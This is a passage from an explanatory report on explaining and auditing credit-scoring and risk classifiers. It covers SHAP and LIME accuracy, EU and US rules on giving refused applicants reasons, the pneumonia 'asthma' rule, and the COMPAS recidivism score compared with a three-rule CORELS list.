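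They treated LIME in the same way and also tested two methods that produce curves directly. A *partial dependence plot* shows the model's average output when one feature is set to a given value for everybody. *Accumulated local effects* add up the small changes in output as a feature moves through its range. The opaque models were random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines, another type of non-linear classifier. These are the average AUC scores for predicting the real outcomes:

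| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Opaque models, average of the four types | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence plots | 0.890 |
| Weighted sum of the raw features | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from accumulated local effects | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer point out that the additive model, the readable option here, is less accurate than the opaque models, and that the model rebuilt from SHAP nearly matches the additive one. A lender that keeps the opaque model and explains it with SHAP would therefore gain accuracy and reveal almost as much as the readable model. They present this as evidence against Rudin's advice to use readable models for important decisions, but say it doesn't settle the question, because their scores don't measure whether people can contest a decision or improve their next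 application.

The accuracy figures are useful, but there are good reasons not to apply the conclusion to a refused applicant. None of the datasets was about credit. The study left out a credit dataset because most of its columns were yes-or-no features, for which curves can't show a difference between the methods. A readable model that included a few pairs of features might also have narrowed the accuracy gap.

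More importantly, the rebuilt model combines explanations from many people, while the applicant gets only her own. In the loan network, SHAP gives her high debt payments 11 points, but it gives the same payments only 5 points for somebody who has been in the job longer. The curve would contain the average, 8. An analyst who sees both explanations can notice that the effect of debt depends on time in the job, but neither applicant can.

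The partial dependence curves also leave out the effects of combinations of features. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, the sum of these curves is the best possible additive summary of a model, so describing an opaque model with them loses exactly what fitting an additive model to it would lose. The opaque model still uses combinations to decide, and a person refused because of one gets an explanation that can't include it. An additive model doesn't use combinations, so a person it refuses can see everything that counted.

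The summary gets worse when features are not independent. Selbæk and Hammer put the loss at 1–2% of R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the summary reproduces, for typical tables, but their results on real data suggest a larger loss. Giving each partial dependence curve a fitted weight raised R² from 0.702 to 0.805. SHAP reached 0.798 without fitted weights, and LIME did worst, at 0.540.

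### Duties in the European Union

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit reference agency, had found her credit standing insufficient. According to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what this requires in practice.

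The Court answered in February 2025, in case C-203/22. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), explains that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Sending her the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. The explanation must also be "easily accessible", according to a passage of the judgment quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

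A short rule list can meet this standard if the bank quotes the rule that applied, and a point score can if the bank sends the applicant her points and the table. But a readable type of model is not enough. A list of a thousand rules would fail for the same reason as a file of weights, unless the bank picked out the part that decided her case.

A bank with a neural network can at least follow the Court's suggestion about different data. It can run the network again with debt payments at 40% of income and tell her that her risk would have been 4% instead of 32%. This is exactly true of the network because the bank ran the network itself, not an approximation. Finding the smallest change that would reverse the decision may take too long for a large network, but a few realistic changes that work may satisfy an applicant. These changes still don't tell her which principles the bank applied to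 her data. According to Zhong and colleagues, a list of Shapley values doesn't either, because it shows how important each feature was but not how the model combined the features. The press release doesn't say that opaque models are forbidden, so courts may still have to decide how much of this explanation a bank can leave out.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions made by a person who relied on a classifier's output. It applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The applicant can ask for an explanation of the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give her this right.

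It is less clear when Article 86 applies. The Act's duties for these high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it arguably already applies, but an applicant can't safely rely on it before December 2027.

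To meet Article 86, a bank has to know how its loan officer used the classifier. If the network recommended refusal but the officer refused because of an unrelated doubt about the applicant's documents, even a perfect explanation of the network would give the applicant the wrong reason.

### Refusal notices in the United States

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific principal reasons or tell her how to get them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score.

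The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this duty to opaque models in its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). A lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding its own model is no excuse. The CFPB warned in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check the accuracy of those explanations.

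The Bureau withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, and the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists it among them. The withdrawal notice, the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), gives general reasons, such as reducing the burden on companies, and doesn't discuss this circular individually. It also describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The Act and the regulation remain in force, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons, but the Bureau has withdrawn its statement of what this means for opaque models.

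An April 2026 rule changed other parts of Regulation B. According to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, its core changes concern unintentional discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes, not refusal notices. The rule was to take effect on July 21, 2026, according to Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026).

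American notices can be less informative than a European explanation. The lender has to name the factors but, according to the official commentary quoted in the circular, "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against the applicant. "Debt payments too high" and "time in the job too short" could be enough for the invented applicant, even if the notice didn't mention that only the combination was a problem. But the lender may name only factors it actually scored, and it must not leave out a principal one.

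A rule list and a point score meet this requirement directly. Whether a network meets it depends on the attribution. The explanation that credited the district as well as income would include a factor the network never used, and the explanation of the guarantor's effect would leave out the only factor that mattered.

Checking an attribution's accuracy is also difficult. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and tested whether common quality measures gave the intact version a better score. One measure, called faithfulness correlation, did so 98% of the time, but two that give higher scores to explanations concentrated on few features did so only 32% and 35% of the time. A lender relying on either of those two would usually choose the damaged explanation.

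State law can require something else. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show a refused customer all the data the AI used, and give her a way to correct mistakes. A bank can do this with any kind of model, because the requirements concern the inputs, not how the model combines them. If the bank's records wrongly show three late payments instead of one, a list of the data would help the customer more than any attribution.

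Accurate reasons can also reveal a factor that deserves scrutiny. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a November 2026 warning from the Federal Reserve that rental and employment records used in lending decisions can serve as proxies for unfair practices. For example, a lender may accurately give "less than two years in the job" as its reason, and the applicant may still be right to object to the use of that factor.

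### Readable models that stay secret

Another reason a lender may not want to quote its rules is that competitors could copy them. The invented rule list has only two rules for refusal, so two refused applicants who compared their letters could reconstruct the whole classifier. Zhong and colleagues worry that companies will choose opaque models to avoid this, and have looked for a way to give true reasons while revealing as little as possible.

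Their method, Faithful Defense, works on rule sets in which an applicant is refused if at least one rule applies. It starts with a rule that applies to the applicant and adds conditions that she also meets. Suppose rule 2 covers 80 of a bank's last 1,000 applicants. The bank could add "and at least one late payment", which might reduce the group to 12, and "and savings of at least three months", which might reduce it to 5. The longer statement is still true, because the bank would refuse everyone it describes, but a competitor would learn from it about only 5 past applicants instead of 80.

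The program looks for the added conditions, up to a limit such as three, that leave the fewest people. Finding the best choice is NP-hard, but a fast version adds whichever condition excludes the most people at each step. If a later applicant fits a reason the bank has already given, the bank gives her the same one, so her letter reveals nothing new.

Zhong and colleagues tested this against a simulated competitor that could submit 2,000 invented applications and train its own model on the answers. On two of the three credit datasets, the competitor's copy usually made more mistakes when the reasons contained the added conditions than when they contained the original rules. Sometimes the copy was no more accurate than one trained without any reasons. The advantage was less clear on the third dataset. No method gives complete protection, because with enough applications a competitor could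 build a copy from the approvals and refusals alone.

The method protects the lender partly by adding conditions to the letter that are true of the applicant but not needed for the decision, which can mislead her. Rule 2, for example, doesn't mention late payments. If the letter does, she may spend a year paying everything on time but keep her debt payments at 45% of income, change jobs and be refused again under the same rule.

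Zhong and colleagues argue that such reasons are faithful because the bank could split rule 2 into one rule for people with a late payment and one for people without. The classifier would give the same answers, and the longer reason would be one of its rules. But their own example shows why this defence is unsatisfying. If the real rule is "income below 5,000", their definition accepts the reason "income below 5,000 and age at most 20". The notice would then cite age, which played no part in the original rule and is a ground on which the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination. The lender could exclude protected features from the added conditions, but other irrelevant features could still mislead the applicant about how to get approved.

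The CJEU instead requires a company that considers part of an explanation a trade secret to give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. National law may not impose a general rule that denies access to trade secrets. Few people would go to an authority or a court over a €10 phone contract, so in most cases the applicant will have only the reasons the company chose to give her.

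## What can an auditor find in a readable model that tests of an opaque one miss?

A refused applicant sees only the reasons the lender sends. An auditor, who examines a classifier against a stated standard but did not build it, can ask for past decisions, permission to run the classifier on new cases, or the stored model itself. Two well-documented cases, one from hospitals and one from criminal courts, show how much it matters whether anyone can read that model.

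### A rule about asthma

In the mid-1990s, a research project in Pittsburgh tried to identify which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight models on the same 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on another 4,352. About 11% of the patients died. The models included a logistic regression, a neural network with about 600 weights, and sets of if-then rules. They could use 46 facts recorded at admission, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma.

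The researchers used each of the eight models to select groups of likely survivors, ranging from 10% to 60% of the patients, and counted the deaths in each group. For any given group size, the models' death rates were within one percentage point of each other. When the group was about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died, whichever model was used.

In a later study of other patients, the best neural network did only slightly better than a rule-based model. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, trained models on 1,601 people and tested them on 686. The network had an AUC of 0.863 and the rule-based model 0.851, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Logistic regression scored only 0.774, which makes the network's advantage look much bigger than in the earlier study. But logistic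 regression had scored 0.828 when trained on only 1,200 of the patients, so something probably went wrong with the final version. The researchers suspect its feature selection.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report that people reading the rules a program had learned from one of the pneumonia datasets found that it gave patients with a history of asthma a *lower* risk of dying. The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious danger for someone with pneumonia, but they concluded that the pattern was probably real (Caruana, 2017, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*). They reasoned that people with asthma notice breathing trouble early and go to a doctor sooner, and that hospitals treat them as urgent cases, often in intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients. This explanation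 fits the data, but it is the doctors' judgement, not a measurement.

The aim of the project was to send low-risk patients home. A model that had learned to class people with asthma as low-risk could therefore have led to them being sent home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) had already warned in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that their data covered only people in hospital. Any model trained on these data relies on the assumption that patients who rarely die in hospital would also rarely die at home. An auditor could have found this warning in the documentation, but it didn't specify which patients the assumption would endanger, whereas the asthma rule identified one such group.

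### Why nobody used the network

Caruana and colleagues were certain that the network had learned the same pattern, because it had learned from the same patients. They don't report testing this, although a simple test was possible without understanding any of the network's weights. They could have changed "asthma" to yes for each test patient without asthma and checked whether the predicted risk fell.

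The researchers could also have repaired the network, for instance by retraining it without the asthma patients. They rejected it because it might have had other faults that they didn't know to look for. For example, if pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers decided to proceed only with models that people could understand, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but someone could correct it by changing one weight from negative to zero or positive.

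More accuracy tests would not have exposed the fault. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, and those with asthma had received the same intensive care, so a model that predicts their survival is usually right. Caruana (2022) notes in slides for a talk that a model scores better on the test set if it learns such patterns. More patients from the same hospitals would have strengthened the evidence for the dangerous rule.

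The rule sets in the 1997 study were not easy to read as a whole, because they contained between 90 and 427 rules. When rules conflicted, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side, so other rules could outweigh the one about asthma. A reader couldn't tell from the asthma rule alone whether the model would send a particular patient home. That is a serious defect for a patient who wants a reason, but it matters less to an auditor, who can investigate any strange rule without knowing how often it decides a case.

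### Editing one term

Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, on the patients from the 1997 study. It has 46 single-feature terms and ten terms for pairs of features. These are its AUC scores and those of the other models they trained:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
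| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |

This comparison leaves out the old network, but they put its lead over logistic regression on these patients at about 0.02, which would make it roughly as accurate as the additive model.

The new model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, and anyone who looked at its graph for asthma could see this. A doctor can correct the model by changing that graph. The model adds up points and converts the total into a probability, and a total of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. If asthma contributes −0.5 points (an invented figure), an otherwise average patient with asthma has a total of −2.7 and a risk of 6%. Changing the −0.5 to +0.5 raises the total to −1.7 and the risk to 15%, and leaves the other terms unchanged. The doctor also has to check the ten pairs, in case one of them involves asthma.

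The data can't provide the correct number because it includes nobody with asthma who stayed at home. Cooper and colleagues pointed out in 1997 that randomly assigning pneumonia patients to home or hospital would be unethical. Somebody with medical knowledge therefore has to choose the number, and the graph at least makes that choice visible.

If the asthma column were deleted before training, other features, such as wheezing, could take over part of its effect, much as "nonalcoholic" substituted for "alcoholic" in perceptron B. Caruana instead advises keeping features like asthma during training and editing their terms afterwards, and recommends the same for race and gender.

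The graphs also showed patterns that the rules had not. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk too, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape because of a peculiarity in the records. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, and for 91% of patients the entry was zero, which meant either "normal" or "not measured". But readers can also see patterns that may mean nothing. The risk jumps at about age 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether doctors treat patients that old differently or the jump is an accident of the data.

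An auditor has to know what a classifier is for before calling anything in it a fault. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating how many customers will survive should want the asthma pattern left in the model, because customers with asthma will go on receiving good care.

### Inferring a secret formula from its scores

The Pittsburgh researchers could look at everything they had built. Outsiders have been able to see much less of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. Northpointe, now called Equivant, calculates the score, a number from 1 to 10, from 137 pieces of information and keeps the formula secret.

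In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis comparing the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) summarise its main finding in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants had received a medium or high score more often than white defendants, while among those who did reoffend, white defendants had more often received a low score.

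Anyone with the records can check these facts about outputs. ProPublica also made a claim about the formula, concluding that being black raised the score even for people of the same sex with the same criminal history. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, object that this conclusion assumes each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount.

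A made-up formula shows why the assumption matters. Suppose a score uses only age and gives 8 points at 20, 4 at 30 and 3 at 40. A third of the defendants are of each age, and group A makes up 70% of the 20-year-olds but only 40% of the others. An analyst who can't see the formula fits a model with a straight line for age and a fixed number of points for belonging to group A. The scores don't fall in a straight line with age, so the best fit partly compensates by giving group A an extra 0.2 points. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the formula uses group membership.

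According to Northpointe's documentation, the score is a weighted sum that changes linearly with age. Rudin and colleagues tested this by looking at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no other risk factors. These scores fell by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.032 up to 50 and by 0.021 after that, rather than at the constant rate the documentation implies. After subtracting this curve, they found that the score did not necessarily depend on race.

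Their reconstruction also needs assumptions, because they had none of the 22 questionnaire items about work, education and drug use. They had to assume that the data included people with the lowest possible risk on those items at most ages, and they acknowledge that only the company could check their result. Northpointe rejected ProPublica's claims of racial bias using a different definition of fairness. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) states that ProPublica's findings "were not validated". This is fair for the claim about the formula but not for the error rates, because Angelino and colleagues found the same difference between black and white defendants.

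### Three rules

Angelino and colleagues wanted to know whether a readable model could replace COMPAS. Their program, CORELS, does for rule lists what GOSDT does for small trees. It adds a price of λ per rule to the share of training cases misclassified, finds the list with the lowest total, and proves that no other list built from the same conditions does better. They set λ to 0.005, so each rule had to prevent about 31 mistakes among some 6,200 training cases to be worth including. They trained and tested the program ten times on different parts of the Broward County data. In seven of the ten rounds it found this list, or one with the same rules in another order:

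1. If the defendant is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new offence.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new offence.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new offence.
4. Otherwise, predict none.

(The example at the start of their article differs only in its second age band, which runs from 21 to 23.) The lists classified 66.5% of defendants correctly on average, and COMPAS 66.0% if a medium or high score counts as predicting a new offence. The results varied by almost two percentage points between rounds, so the two are equally accurate for practical purposes. Neither is very accurate, since always predicting no new offence would be right 54% of the time.

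A reader can check every case the list distinguishes. There are three age groups (18 to 20, 21 or 22, and older), two sexes and three ranges of prior offences (none or one, two or three, and more), which makes 18 combinations. The list predicts a new offence for ten of them. Oddly, it predicts no new offence for a 20-year-old woman with two prior offences, but it does predict one if she reaches 21 without offending again. COMPAS's predictions may change just as oddly, but nobody outside the company can check them in this way.

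### Reading and sampling

By searching the list for the word "male", an auditor can also find that sex can decide a case, which many auditors would object to. Reading the list also proves that sex never matters for anyone aged 21 or over, because only the first rule uses it. Race appears nowhere in the list, so changing only a defendant's race can never change the prediction.

An auditor can still easily search a set of 400 rules for a word, but when many rules overlap, it can be very hard to prove that a condition never affects the output. The same proof is very hard for an input to a neural network. If all the weights leading out of the input are zero, the network can't be using it, but if some are nonzero, the network may or may not be using it.

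An auditor who can only run the classifier has to rely on samples. If a fault affects a share *p* of inputs, the probability that *n* random tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To meet the fault at least once with 95% probability, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a fault that affects 1 input in 10,000, *n* is 29,956 tests, more than twice the number of patients in the 1997 pneumonia database. The database's test set of 4,352 patients would have had a 35% chance of including anyone affected by such a fault.

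If 30,000 random tests find no fault, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that faults affect at most about 1 input in 10,000. This holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, so a hospital with different patients would need new tests.

Suppose somebody has hidden a rule in a classifier that approves any application in which 13 yes-or-no features have particular values. If all combinations are equally likely, the rule affects 1 application in 8,192, and an auditor needs about 24,500 random tests to have a 95% chance of triggering it. In a written rule set, the same rule is a single line with 13 conditions, and an auditor reading the set would probably notice it from its length alone.

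The calculation also assumes that the auditor will recognise a fault when they see it. The data included asthma patients, and the models predicted their outcomes correctly, but nothing in the records showed that using those predictions to send patients home would be dangerous. Random testing can't reveal a fault when the predictions match the recorded labels, however many tests the auditor runs.

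Some tests avoid this problem because they need no correct answers. An auditor can take a defendant's data, change only the sex, and compare the two outputs. If the output stays the same for 30,000 random defendants, sex probably matters for fewer than 1 in 10,000. For most purposes this is nearly as good as a proof, but somebody has to decide to test for sex. An auditor could vary the 46 pneumonia features one at a time, in 1,035 pairs, or in 15,180 sets of three. A computer can test them all, but somebody then has to judge which of the thousands of effects are medically absurd.

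### Five levels of access

What an auditor can establish depends on what the owner of the classifier hands over:

| Access | What it allows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the model | Checking the stated features and purpose | Whether the software matches the description |
| Past cases with their scores | Measuring error rates for different groups | What a person's score would be if one fact changed |
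| Running the model on chosen inputs | Changing one fact at a time, random testing | Rare faults that nobody thought to test |
| The stored model | Searching and proving, if its form permits | Whether the training records were right |
| The training data and its history | Checking labels, gaps and coding | Anything that nobody recorded |

The researchers who studied COMPAS had a description of it and past cases. Being able to run it themselves would have settled most of the dispute about age. They could have entered the same answers with ages of 25, 35 and 45 and seen whether the score fell in a straight line. Northpointe could allow this without publishing the formula, although enough runs would let a competitor reconstruct much of it.

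Members of the Pittsburgh project had all five kinds of access to their own network and still didn't trust it with patients. COMPAS is a fairly simple weighted sum if its documentation is roughly right, so its secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than its form. An auditor should find out whether a classifier's secrecy or its form is the obstacle, because a court order or a contract can remove only the secrecy.

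### What the inside of a network adds

Work from 2025 and 2026 on language models gives some idea of what an auditor could gain from a network's weights. In the best example, Gao and colleagues used the bracket-counting circuit in OpenAI's sparse model to predict a mistake before they had seen the model make it. An auditor without the weights would have found the mistake only by thinking to test very long nested lists or by coming across one by chance.

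Running the full model to confirm the prediction was essential, because some of Drori's pruned circuits failed on sentences that the full model usually got right. An auditor who had studied only one of those circuits would have reported a fault that the model mostly didn't have.

An auditor also can't expect to cover a whole network in this way, because most weights still have no reliable description, even in the sparse models. So at present the weights are most useful for finding questions, which the auditor then has to answer by running the model. None of these experiments compared auditors who had the weights with auditors who didn't, so they don't show how many more faults an auditor would find with the weights. They also concern language models, and a bank's loan-decision network might be easier or harder to study.

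### Faults that survive reading

The three-rule list does not use race, yet its errors differ between black and white defendants in much the same way as those of COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues offer a likely explanation. In the Broward County data, black defendants were younger on average and had more prior offences (4.4, against 2.6 for white defendants). A rule based on age and prior offences therefore predicts new offences for more of them, including more of those who do not reoffend. Checking the list for race would not reveal this difference. An auditor needs outcome data for each group to find it, just as with an opaque model. With the readable list, the auditor can then see which two features produce the difference and argue about whether a court should use them.

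Sometimes an auditor can raise this kind of question from the list of inputs alone. The COMPAS questionnaire covers how often defendants have barely enough money to get by and whether a parent ever went to prison. A critic can object to these questions without knowing what weight the formula gives the answers.

Reading the rules can't show whether the labels they were learned from were right, because the rules would look equally sensible either way. In the Broward County data, "reoffending" means facing a new criminal charge within two years. The label is therefore wrong for people who commit a crime and are never caught, and for people whom the police charge by mistake. If the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, the label also partly reflects where people live.

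A model's input data can also be wrong. Rudin and colleagues found many people with long criminal histories and low COMPAS scores, and could not tell whether the scores came from errors in the data, errors in the calculation or were the formula's correct output. With the three-rule list, a "no" for somebody with five prior offences must be an error. Such errors can still happen with simple scores. Angelino and colleagues mention that courts have used wrong values of the Public Safety Assessment, a published score with only nine factors.

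Finally, someone has to notice that a visible rule is wrong. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what every doctor on the project believed. An equally dangerous rule that sounded plausible might have gone unnoticed. Seeing a model's weights can also make people less likely to correct its mistakes, as the experiments with apartment prices showed. An auditor who reads a model should therefore work with an expert in the subject, and should ask for the expert's own estimates before showing them the rules.
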